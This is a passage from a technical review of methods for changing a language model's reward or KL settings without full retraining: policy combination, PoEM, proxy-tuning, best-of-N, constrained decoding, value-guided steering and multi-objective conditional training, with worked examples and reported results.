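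The policy trained on the first reward always gives response 1, and the policy trained on the second always gives response 2. Under an equal mix of the two rewards, both responses score 0, and the best response is either 3 or 4, whichever scores ½. The two policies are the same in either case, so there is no way to tell from them which response is best.

Shi and colleagues prove more generally that combining policies is safe only if the penalty's slope becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero. This steepness keeps the policy from giving zero probability to any response that the reference model can produce. KL divergence has this property, but total variation and chi-squared divergence, two other common measures of distance, don't. Without it, the loss from combining policies can be arbitrarily large.

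Other suitable penalties require different rules. GRPO's usual KL term, which goes in the loss, leads to a policy proportional to π_ref/(c − r), where c is a constant and r is the reward. Averaging rewards then means averaging the reciprocals of the probability ratios rather than their logarithms. In the three-answer example, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the correct policy for the equal mix is (0.560, 0.215, 0.224), whereas the geometric mean gives (0.530, 0.204, 0.266). The product rule is a reasonable approximation here, but it isn't exact even after perfect training.

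Ordinary training also does not reach the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues prove that if every log-probability is within L of its optimal value, and the optimal and trained policies are all within C nats of KL divergence from the reference, the combined policy loses at most 2e^C·L. The bound is useful only for policies close to the reference, because the multiplier 2e^C grows from 5.4 at C = 1 to about 44,000 at C = 10.

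### An older rule for either-or objectives

Control theorists combined solutions under KL penalties before anyone applied the idea to language models. Emanuel Todorov developed much of the theory in the 2000s, and *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2020) extends it to teams of drones.

A system's passive dynamics are the probabilities with which it would move between states without intervention. A controller can change those probabilities, and the total cost is then the KL divergence between the new and old ones, plus a cost for each state the system visits and a final cost h for the state where it stops. The passive dynamics therefore correspond to the reference policy, and −h corresponds to the reward divided by β.

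Let V(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−V(x)), which Song and colleagues call the desirability. The usual equation for V contains a minimum over all controllers, but the equation for z is linear. So if a new task's exponentiated final cost is a weighted sum of old ones,

exp(−h_new) = w₁·exp(−h₁) + w₂·exp(−h₂)

then the same weighted sum gives z in every state. The optimal controller is an ordinary weighted average of the old controllers, with weights proportional to w₁z₁(x) and w₂z₂(x). Those weights change from state to state.

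For a language model, this corresponds to the reward β·log[w₁·exp(r₁/β) + w₂·exp(r₂/β)]. This reward is high when an answer does well on either r₁ or r₂, while a weighted sum favours answers that do reasonably well on both. With equal weights and β = 1, the combined reward is about (1.43, 0.62, 1.43), and the optimal policy is (0.600, 0.160, 0.240). This policy is a 40%/60% average of the two trained policies, weighted in proportion to their normalising sums Z, which are 2.79 and 4.19.

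Under this rule, the developer can sample exactly by picking one policy at random in those proportions for each prompt and using it to generate the whole response. But the proportions depend on Z for that prompt, which the developer has to estimate. Few developers would use the rule for an assistant, because they want answers that are both correct and brief, not just one or the other. It suits tasks with several acceptable outcomes, such as a drone that may deliver to any of several warehouses.

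### A new reference model

When a developer gets a better base model, the old log-ratio can supply the reward:

π_new(y) ∝ π_new_ref(y) · π_old(y)/π_old_ref(y)

For the new reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) used earlier, this gives (0.042, 0.173, 0.784), the same optimum as training from that reference with r1.

Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning transfer the effect of training between models of different sizes. Proxy-tuning trains a small model and adds the resulting change in its logits to the logits of a large model that has not been fine-tuned. Emulated fine-tuning can transfer the effect from small to large or from large to small. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* describes proxy-tuning as competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on various benchmarks. Running the trained and untrained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model alongside a 70-billion-parameter model adds about 20%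 to the computation per token.

The formula is exact for whole responses but not for single tokens. The small model's log-ratio for the first token of a proof depends partly on how well that model could finish the proof. Training may have taught the small model to avoid a difficult method that the larger model could carry out, and proxy-tuning would then steer the larger model away from it too. A preference for short or polite answers should transfer more reliably, because it depends less on ability.

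### A reward that no model has trained on

These rules apply only when the new reward is a known combination of old ones. For other rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues estimate a combination from data. They call the trained policies "experts", and their method, PoEM, has four steps.

1. Sample several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set and score them with the new reward.
2. Calculate how much each expert raised or lowered the log-probability of each response, and centre these log-ratios and the scores within each prompt.
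3. Use linear regression to find the weights α_k for which β·Σ α_k·φ_k best predicts the scores, φ_k being the log-ratio of expert k.
4. Generate each token from the reference model's logits plus the weighted changes that the experts make to them.

The developer doesn't need the experts' original reward functions, because the experts' log-ratios take the place of the rewards. If the reward functions are available, the developer can use their scores in the regression instead.

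Suppose the new reward in the three-answer example is (0, 1, 0), which favours B. Neither existing policy favours B, but the reward equals 2 − r1 − r2, so the regression gives both experts a weight of −1. The combined policy is (0.330, 0.538, 0.132), which is the exact optimum. With only three answers, these two experts can reproduce any reward. Real prompts have far more possible responses than there are experts, so most rewards cannot be reproduced this way.

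A coverage score estimates whether a particular reward can be met by combining the trained models. It is the share of the reward's variation among responses to the same prompt that the regression explains, measured on prompts left out of the fit. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over predicting each prompt's average reward.

If the combination predicts the reward of every whole response to within ε, apart from a constant for each prompt, the combined policy is guaranteed to achieve an objective value within 2ε of the best possible. Coverage is weaker evidence because it averages over sampled responses. The calibration set could miss a rare response that exploits a flaw in the reward, even if that response would have a large effect on what training would produce.

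### PoEM on combined rewards

Hamidieh and colleagues trained most of their experts from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using LoRA. They trained four sets of experts using PPO with reward models, and two more using GRPO and DPO with 20 rewards that a program can calculate, such as readability or the share of nouns. They then trained another policy on each target reward to see how well PoEM had predicted that policy.

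When the target was a weighted sum of reward models, PoEM's reward gain over the reference model was 0.78 to 1.08 times that of a newly trained policy. In all 11 of these cases, PoEM's token probabilities were also closer to the trained policy's than the reference model's were.

Combining GRPO or DPO models required an extra adjustment because both methods discard the scale of the reward. A policy trained on a mixture of rewards therefore moves about as far from the reference as one trained on a single reward. But averaging the log-ratios of several unrelated experts partly cancels them, so the combination doesn't move far enough. For k equally weighted and uncorrelated experts, multiplying the average by √k corrects the shortfall. Estimating the correction from the measured correlations raised recovery to between 0.83 and 1.00.

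For GRPO, PoEM was closer to the trained policy than the reference was on all 32 combined rewards. For DPO, it was closer on only 13 of 32, and its typical distance was slightly larger than the reference's. PoEM had reached a similar reward but produced different text from the trained policy. One possible reason is that DPO's loss doesn't constrain the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, so separately trained experts may change them in unrelated ways.

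Reinforcement learning doesn't produce exactly the same policy each time, so a second training run is a useful comparison for PoEM. On nine GRPO targets, PoEM had the same median reward error as a rerun with the prompts in a different order, although the rerun had the smaller error on six. Using only the expert with the largest weight did about as well as PoEM across the GRPO targets, so matching the reward isn't strong evidence for the method by itself.

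The mathematics experiment is more convincing because it measured two behaviours. With one expert for correctness and one for length, PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The best single expert was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

### PoEM on new rewards

In a harder test, Hamidieh and colleagues removed one expert at a time and predicted it from the others, using only the removed expert's reward. They counted coverage above 0.3 as high for the first two sets in the table. None of the reward-model experts reached 0.3, so the team split those experts at the median of a modified score that ignores average differences between experts.

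| Experts | Coverage | Median share of reward gain | Closer to the trained policy than the reference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 20 programmed rewards | High | 0.55 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO, 20 programmed rewards | Low | 0.22 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO, 20 programmed rewards | High | 0.69 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO, 20 programmed rewards | Low | 0.29 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO, 10 reward models | Upper half | 0.60 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO, 10 reward models | Lower half | 0.43 | 3 of 5 |

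A prediction counted as a failure if it both recovered less than half of the reward gain and ended no closer to the trained policy than the reference was. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, all with DPO experts, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage. This standard is lenient, and even with high coverage, a typical prediction missed between a third and almost half of the available gain.

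Recovery stayed low for poorly covered rewards even when the combination's strength was increased. For the GRPO experts, quadrupling the strength raised median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 when coverage was high, but the median reached only 0.26 when coverage was low. The experts hadn't learned the change these rewards required, so amplifying what they had learned couldn't produce it.

Coverage was also unreliable as an absolute measure. Four other reward-model experts had coverage scores close to zero, yet PoEM recovered 0.56 to 0.83 of their gains because the reward models largely agreed. A developer can use the score to rank candidate rewards for one set of experts, but the same threshold may not work for another set.

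PoEM did better than the rewards alone would suggest. When one of the ten experts trained on varied reward models was left out, the other nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in its reward, while the other nine log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in its log-ratio. Training on different rewards seems to have taught this small model many of the same behaviours. It isn't clear whether that holds for larger models or longer training, since a more capable model might learn more distinct responses to each reward.

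In its most practical success, PoEM combined five experts trained with smaller reward models to predict the effect of PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. It matched the full reward gain and was closer to the target policy than a second PPO run was on 325 of 347 prompts. However, the smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one, so this test was closer to a change in reward model size than to a new objective. With nine experts from unrelated reward models, PoEM recovered only 60% of the gain, less than the 70% from sampling 16 reference answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

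Few scores are needed to set the weights. On the programmed combinations, about 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full calibration set of 323 prompts. With 25 prompts, recovery fell by 0.18 for the DPO experts and 0.26 for the GRPO experts. Human raters could also score a few hundred responses, although PoEM's tests used only automatic scores.

### Combining tokens instead of responses

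All these formulas multiply the probabilities of whole responses, but the programs multiply the probabilities of individual tokens. The results differ when the policies assign similar probabilities to the start of a response but different probabilities to what follows.

Suppose that two policies both start with X half the time and Y half the time. After X, the first policy ends with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, while the second does the reverse. After Y, both choose evenly between "a" and "b". The geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities for a whole response is 0.5·√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15 for each response starting with X and 0.25 for each one starting with Y. After scaling these values to sum to 1, 37.5% of responses start with X. Combining the policies token by token instead gives X a probability of 50%, because they agree on the first token's probabilities and their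 later disagreement doesn't affect that step.

Hamidieh and colleagues measured this error by drawing 64 responses to each of 16 prompts and reweighting them to follow the whole-response formula. For combinations of two, four and eight experts, the two distributions differed by 0.6 to 2.7 nats over responses of up to 96 tokens. But correcting the error changed the average reward by no more than 0.03 standard deviations and moved the result further from the policy that training produced. So something other than the token-level shortcut limited PoEM on short answers. The experiment didn't include longer answers, which give the policies more opportunities to diverge.

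### The cost of running several models

Combining models avoids training costs but adds a cost to every answer.

| Change | Models that process each token |
|---|---|
| KL coefficient | Trained policy and reference |
| Weights between k rewards | k policies, plus the reference unless the exponents add up to one |
| Reference model | New reference, old policy and old reference |
| New reward, with k experts | k experts and the reference |

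LoRA experts can share most of their weights, which saves memory, but each still has to process the text separately.

The earlier figures give a rough estimate of when running an extra model uses as much chip time as retraining. An extra 8-billion-parameter model needs 1.6 × 10¹³ operations for a 1,000-token answer. At 1% of an H100's capacity, that takes 1.6 seconds, so the extra model matches the chip time of a 105-hour DPO run after about 240,000 answers. At 10% of capacity, it takes about 2.4 million answers. A popular assistant would pass either number quickly, but an internal tool might never reach it. The threshold is higher for large reinforcement learning runs. The 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* Think run used 95,900 H100-hours, as much as running one extra model of that size for about 5.4 million answers of 10,000 tokens each, again at 1% of capacity.

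Many developers could avoid running two models permanently by combining them only to choose a value of β, then training one model at that value. "Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models" (DeRa) tested this on Zephyr-7B, which was originally trained at β = 0.1. Combined with its reference model at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 0.2, Zephyr-7B kept most of its chat quality. A model then trained at β = 0.2 scored 7.23 out of 10 on a chat test, against 7.37 for the original, and did better on mathematics. This approach still requires a training run, but only for the chosen value instead of for every candidate.

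## Can a new reward steer an unchanged model as it writes?

Combining trained policies works poorly when the new reward differs from everything those policies learned. In one such case, Hamidieh and colleagues did better with best-of-N, which draws several answers from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no earlier training on a related reward. Other methods use a reward to guide each word as the model writes. These also leave the policy's weights unchanged, but several rely on a smaller helper model that has to be retrained instead.

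### Best-of-N

The developer samples N complete answers, scores each one and shows the user the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a reward model, a judge model or a program that counts words, and the developer can switch to a new one immediately, without retraining the model that writes the answers.

Larger values of N move the output further from the reference policy. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer, so that u is 0.5 for a median answer and close to 1 for one of the best. If no answers tie, a sampled answer wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so

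π_N(y) = N · u(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y)

The log-ratio is log N + (N − 1)·log u. Among winning answers, log u averages −1/N, which gives

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N

Ties make the true divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign* that results assuming no ties are reasonably tight when each individual answer is unlikely. For N = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used would take about 60,000 samples per question.

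The factor u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1)·log u), so best-of-N is a KL-regularised optimum for the reward log u with β = 1/(N − 1). It also wins comparisons almost as often as any policy with the same KL divergence could. A best-of-16 answer outscores an ordinary reference answer 94.12% of the time, and the maximum at that divergence is 94.13%.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, whereas the optimum for the original reward also depends on their size. In the three-answer example with r1, best-of-3 gives probabilities of (0.125, 0.387, 0.488). With β = 1, this achieves an objective value of 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.03. If C's reward rose from 2 to 10, the best-of-3 probabilities would stay the same, but the optimal model would answer C more than 99.9% of the time. To account for the size of the scores, a developer can pick one of the N answers at random with probability proportional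 to exp(r/β), which approaches the optimum as N grows.

The developer also has to choose which model to sample from. Sampling from a policy trained on the old reward keeps that reward partly in effect, just as using that policy as the KL reference does. With r1 reversed to (2, 1, 0), best-of-3 sampling gives answer A 88% of the time from the reference model but only 45% from the old optimum.

### Changing a safety limit

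Some objectives include a limit as well as a score. For example, the goal may be to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmfulness below a set level. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method for handling such limits. LARA uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harmfulness, and combines their scores into r − m·c, where the multiplier m sets how heavily harm counts.

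For any fixed m, the best policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the combined score. Its average cost never rises as m increases, so a binary search can find the smallest m that meets the limit. Suppose that answer C in the three-answer example is risky and has a cost of 1, while the other two have a cost of 0. If the rules allow risky answers 30% of the time, the search gives m = 0.96 and the policy (0.266, 0.434, 0.300). If the company tightens the limit to 10%, m rises to 2.31 and the policy becomes (0.342, 0.558, 0.100). The new limit requires a new value of m, but neither scorer needs retraining.

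Chittepu and colleagues estimated m from 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range as a precaution. The table shows their results for different limits on Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20. Lower costs mean safer answers, and zero has no special meaning.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier m | Measured average cost |
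|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | – |

The multiplier rises sharply near −4.50, and no multiplier meets −5.00, presumably because even the least harmful of 20 answers is worse than that on average. Meeting a stricter rule would require more samples or a model that writes safe answers more often.

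The team compared LARA with trained policies on 1,024 prompts. When separate reward and cost models judged the answers, best-of-20 with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a safety constraint, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the policy against both scorers, gave the best balance. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing m made almost no difference. The team thinks this is because GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. But some of the measured safety gain may also reflect quirks that the scoring models share.

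A limit on average cost also allows rare, severe failures if the other answers are safe enough to offset them.

### Using the model's own probabilities as the score

When a developer can state the new preference in words, the model may be able to act as its own scorer. *REAR* compares how likely the model considers an answer with and without the preference in the prompt. The score of an answer y to a question x with a stated preference p is

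S(y) = (1 − λ)·log π(y | x) + λ·log π(y | x, p)

With λ = 1, the formula gives the answer's ordinary log-probability. Larger values favour answers the preference makes more likely. The formula has the same form as DeRa's, with the prompted model in place of a trained policy, but here it only ranks answers the model has already written. That may be why the default of λ = 20 works, even though DeRa's output broke down at λ = 5.

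The derivation assumes that the model is already optimal for some reward, and it defines the preference part as whatever the question part does not explain. The evidence that the method works must therefore come from its test results. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first three tests, from the PrefEval benchmark, a user reveals a preference, such as disliking games, and later asks a question to which it applies. The last test scores answers against detailed individual instructions.

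| Test | Ordinary answer | Best-of-16, model asked to judge | Best-of-16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Implied preference, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Implied preference, free answer | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Individual instructions | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |

With best-of-16 sampling, REAR also did better than an external 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks. The wording of the preference mattered little as long as it was relevant. On a mathematics test, REAR scored 82.6% with an instruction to check rigorously and 81.8% with a plain "step by step" instruction. With an instruction to write creative fiction, it scored 74.8%, about the same as ordinary decoding.

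Using REAR for a new preference requires only a sentence stating it, but the model must be able to act on that sentence. When five unrelated exchanges separated the stated preference from the question, the ordinary score fell from 67.0 to 13.3, and REAR with tree search raised it only to 33.4. Higher values of λ improved adherence to the preference but made the answers less helpful.

### Steering each token

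Best-of-N uses most of its computation on answers it discards. A value function can avoid this by steering the model as it writes a single answer.

The exact rule follows from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. Let s be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let

V(s) = β · log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer from s. Adding up the optimum's probabilities for every answer that begins with s gives a total proportional to π_ref(s)·exp(V(s)/β). Dividing the total for s plus one more token t by the total for s gives the probability of that token:

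π\*(t | s) = π_ref(t | s) · exp( [V(s,t) − V(s)] / β )

A token becomes more likely if it leads to better endings than the reference model could expect before writing it.

Suppose answer A in the three-answer example starts with "No", while B and C both start with "Yes". The reference model starts with each word half the time, and after "Yes" it continues to B 60% of the time and to C 40%. With r1 and β = 1, V is 0 after "No" and log(0.6e + 0.4e²) = 1.52 after "Yes". The rule therefore raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 82%. Applying it again to the next token gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the same policy that perfect training would reach.

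Nobody can compute V exactly for real text, so the methods learn an approximation. Controlled Decoding trains a network to predict the average reward of the reference model's completions of an unfinished answer. In the example, using this plain average instead of V changes the result slightly, to (0.198, 0.285, 0.517). GenARM trains a language model on preference pairs and scores a whole response by summing that model's token log-probabilities, so each token has its own score.

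An ordinary reward model isn't a good substitute for a value function, because it learns to score only finished answers. Chittepu and colleagues tested ARGS, which applies a full-answer reward model to partial answers, and PARGS, which trains a scorer by giving every partial answer the label of the finished one. Both did poorly on helpfulness. Controlled Decoding was the strongest of the three token-level methods, but all three got lower helpfulness scores from the separate reward model than the unsteered model did.

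A value function is trained to predict one reward, so it must be retrained when the reward changes. The policy stays fixed, so the developer can save the reference model's answers and rescore them for each new reward. With 100,000 saved answers of 1,000 tokens each, an 8-billion-parameter scorer and a 1-billion-parameter value network, rescoring and training take about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 14% of the PPO run in the earlier example.

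### Tree search with a small guide

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, obtain a value estimate from two small language models, one trained for the objective and one not. Applying the token rule to every token in an unfinished answer gives

β · log[π\*(s) / π_ref(s)] = V(s) − V(prompt)

The log-ratio of an unfinished answer therefore measures how promising the answer is. Ding and colleagues use the small models' log-ratio to guide a search through the tree of a much larger model's possible continuations. Each round of the search has four steps.

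1. The program follows the most promising branch to its end. It favours branches that it has rarely visited and that the large model considers likely, especially where the large model is uncertain about the next token.
2. The large model proposes several continuations, each one or more tokens long.
3. The two small models score each continuation by their log-ratio.
4. The best score passes back up the branch and guides the next round.

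After a fixed number of rounds, the program collects finished answers from the best branches and returns the one with the highest log-ratio. Passing back the best score instead of the average made a large difference, raising the rating from a separate reward model from 1.46 to 2.18 for Llama3-8B on summarisation.

Guidance from two GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, raised Llama3-8B's summarisation score from 1.89 to 2.19. For instruction following, the guides were 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The trained one scored 0.64 on its own, yet the guides raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.90 to 1.33, so a guide can improve a model that is better than itself. Across eight models and two judges, the tree search came first in 12 of 16 comparisons. A simpler beam search won the other four, all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama3-8B-Instruct, which were already strong.

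When the reward changes, the developer retrains only the small trained model that guides the large one. A DPO run on a 124-million-parameter model takes less than 2% of the computation of the same run on an 8-billion-parameter model. The theory assumes that the small models' probabilities closely follow the large model's, which is more plausible for tone or sentiment than for difficult reasoning.

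### When retraining becomes cheaper

Generating a 1,000-token answer with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes another 1.6 × 10¹³. Compared with generating a single answer, best-of-16 adds 15 answers and 16 scores, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per question. The PPO run in the earlier example took 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so PPO uses less computation overall than best-of-16 after about 32,000 questions.

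| Method | KL bound | Extra operations per question | Questions until PPO uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 143,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 32,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7,900 |
| Value network, 1B | – | 2 × 10¹² | 7 million |

The last row includes retraining the value network. Both PPO and best-of-N need a scorer for the new reward, so building one doesn't affect the comparison.

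An internal tool that answers 100 questions a day would take almost a year to reach 32,000 questions, while an assistant that answers a million a day would take 46 minutes. The threshold is lower when measured in chip time. If generation again runs at 1% of an H100's capacity, best-of-16 adds about 25 seconds of chip time, or 1.4 cents, per question, and uses as much chip time as the PPO run after about 8,000 questions. But a developer who retrains may also have to search for new settings. Nine full DPO runs would cost about $1,900 in total, as much as best-of-16 on 140,000 questions.

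A developer can use best-of-N immediately and train later. The selected answers are examples of the behaviour the new reward favours, and several methods train a policy to imitate them, so that it can produce a similar answer with one sample instead of N.

### Limits of steering

Best-of-N can only choose from the answers the model samples. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 16 samples will include it 1.6% of the time. If that answer's reward were 10β higher than the others', the KL-regularised optimal policy would produce it 96% of the time. Training could approach that rate if the answer came up during training. Token-level steering can also make rare answers more common, but only if the value function scores their opening tokens highly.

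Steering also favors answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. If a reward model wrongly gives its highest scores to 1 in 1,000 answers, picking the best of 16 returns one of them 1.6% of the time, and picking the best of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. In Ding and colleagues' instruction-following test, choosing the best of N answers by the small models' log-ratio lowered Llama3-8B's score from −0.68 without selection to −1.28.

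Choosing tokens by a score alone is even riskier. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) steers a DPO-trained model by picking the token with the largest log-ratio between its probabilities under that model and under the reference model. This strengthens the model's existing objective but can't add a new one. Without restrictions, it typically produces degenerate text, because the ratio is unreliable for rare tokens and small for ordinary words to which both models assign high probability. The method therefore allows only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With this filter, the average reward of one Llama model rose from 0.68 to 2.21, compared with 0.85 for best-of-2. A method that steers towards a new reward could use the same filter.

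Users may notice the delay. *REAR* reports that an ordinary answer on PrefEval took 0.2 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. Best-of-16 took 14 times as long with REAR and 23.5 times as long with an external reward model, and tree search took 48 times as long. A best-of-N system also can't show the first word until it has generated and scored every answer, whereas token-level steering can display text as the model writes it.

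The methods need different levels of access to the model. Best-of-N needs only finished text, so it works with a commercial model whose weights are private. REAR needs the probabilities of the tokens in each answer under two prompts, and token-level steering needs the probabilities of many possible next tokens, which a provider may not reveal.

### Training a model for best-of-N

A policy that is best for single answers may not be best for best-of-N. Suppose that one policy's answers always beat 70% of the reference model's answers, while a second policy's answers beat 95% half the time and 10% the other half. The first policy is better for single answers, since the second beats only 52.5% on average. With best-of-4, the second beats about 90% on average, while the first still beats 70%.

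Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any such generation procedure, ordinary KL-regularised training produces the best policy if the reward is transformed in the right way. The exact transformation depends on the policy that training is meant to find, so they approximate it. They replace each answer's score with u, the share of the reference policy's answers that it beats, then apply a fixed function suited to the procedure and run ordinary RLHF on the result. For best-of-4, their exact formula, evaluated at the reference policy, gives a reward proportional to u⁷. Since u⁷ rises by only 0.02 between the 50th and 60th percentiles but by 0.52 between the 90th and the 100th, training favours policies that occasionally produce excellent answers.

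The same method can protect against users who resample until a model gives a harmful answer. Training then has to improve the worst of N answers instead of the best. Across tests of helpfulness, summarisation and harmlessness, the method improved win rates under these procedures by up to 3–8% over other training methods.

A developer who expects to use best-of-N can therefore benefit from training for it. When the reward changes, the function for best-of-N still applies, but the developer has to recalculate u with the new scorer and train again to get the same benefit. Until then, best-of-N with the new scorer still works, but it samples from a policy trained for best-of-N under the old reward.

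## Can one model be trained in advance for many objectives?

Best-of-N and token-level steering leave the policy's weights unchanged but add computation to every answer. A developer who can list the likely rewards beforehand can instead train one policy that takes the objective as an input, then change the balance between those rewards by changing the input.

### Training across many weightings

Let w be a list of weights for the rewards r₁, …, r_k, and write the policy as π(y|x,w). Training maximises

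E_w [ E[Σ_j w_j·r_j(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x,w) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The outer average is over weightings the developer samples during training. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) also sample β, the strength of the KL penalty, so the model takes it as an input too.

If the network could represent any policy for each w, it would learn the KL-regularised optimum for every weighting, just as separate runs would. A network that ignored w could at best learn the optimum for the average weighting. In the three-answer example with r1 = (0, 1, 2), r2 = (2, 0, 0) and β = 1, the optimal policy for equal weights is (0.567, 0.206, 0.227). For a user who cares only about r1, that policy has an objective value of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for the untrained reference and a best possible value of 1.03.

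The methods differ in how w reaches the network. The simplest way is to write it into the prompt. Others use w to change the network's parameters. For example, *Conditional Language Policy* averages copies of selected layers, while *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Panacea, that puts the weights into the singular values of low-rank adapters. (Singular values set how strongly a matrix acts in each direction.)

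### Writing the rewards into the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, avoid reinforcement learning. Their method, RiC, teaches a model to write answers that earn requested scores.

1. Reward models score every answer in an existing dataset, and a program writes the rescaled scores into the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce each answer, good or bad, when it sees those scores.
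2. The developer asks the model for new answers with the maximum score on all rewards but one. The reward models score the results, and a filter discards answers that fall below a threshold on every reward. Fine-tuning continues on the remaining answers and a filtered part of the original data.
3. When someone uses the model, a program converts their weights into requested scores. With N rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets its maximum score, and the others get proportionally less.

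If the tutoring service weighted correctness at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2, the prompt would specify the highest correctness score and a brevity score 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

With Llama 2 7B, RiC achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than separate PPO runs at five weightings. It took 153 GPU-hours, compared with 1,477 for the five PPO runs, or about 295 each. RiC therefore took about half as many GPU-hours as retraining once with PPO. Training one model instead of five accounts for a fivefold reduction, and replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning accounts for the rest.

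RiC learns by imitating answers with the requested scores, so it doesn't optimise for the KL-regularised optimum. Requesting a score therefore doesn't guarantee an answer that achieves it.

### Averaging parameters during training

Wang and colleagues keep reinforcement learning and supply w through the model's parameters. Their method, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), gives the network one copy of certain layers for each reward. At every training step, the program samples a prompt, a weighting w and a strength for the KL penalty. It averages the copies in proportion to w, then mixes in the reference model's parameters, giving them more weight when the penalty is stronger. The resulting network generates an answer, and the program updates the copies to increase the weighted reward minus the penalty.

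Rewarded Soups averages parameters in the same way, but only after training a separate model for each reward. CLP mixes its copies during training, so it can correct combinations that work badly.

The main tests used a 220-million-parameter summariser and pairs of conflicting rewards, such as one that favoured concise, factual summaries and one that favoured longer ones. CLP mostly achieved better combinations of the two rewards than Rewarded Soups when it copied the whole network or just the attention layers. Writing the reward weights into the prompt also beat Rewarded Soups, but changing those weights had less effect on the summaries. Copying only the final layer gave little control too.

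When one of three rewards received all the weight, Rewarded Soups did better than CLP, which shares one network across weightings. At that setting, Rewarded Soups is a model trained only for that reward, whereas CLP had to spread the same number of training steps over many weightings. Training CLP for longer might close the gap, but it would also reduce the amount of training saved by sharing a network.

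CLP can also replace DeRa for changing β. It reached a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence in about half the generation time, because only one network processes each token.

### Newer methods

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train with PPO and put the reward weights at the start of the prompt. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), aims both to maximize the weighted reward and to make each average reward match its weight. For weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the two average rewards should be close to 0.3 and 0.7. This second goal changes the optimum and makes it depend on the scale of each reward model.

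The team measured hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one of a method's settings equals or beats on both rewards. MOC scored 14.2 to RiC's 6.7 for humour and helpfulness, and 10.2 to RiC's 9.3 for harmlessness and helpfulness. RiC did not clearly beat separate PPO runs in this comparison, but it did in Yang and colleagues' own tests, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the setup.

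Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, use GRPO and one adapter per objective. In their method, LambdaMix, the parameters of each adapted layer are

W(w) = W₀ + s · Σ_j w_j·B_jA_j

where W₀ is the frozen original, B_jA_j is the adapter for objective j and s is a fixed scale. The mixed model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The program standardises each reward within the group, combines the rewards using the same w, and updates the adapters. Training starts with equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones.

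They tested whether w has to control both the adapters and the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each range is the highest average score minus the lowest across eleven weightings.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
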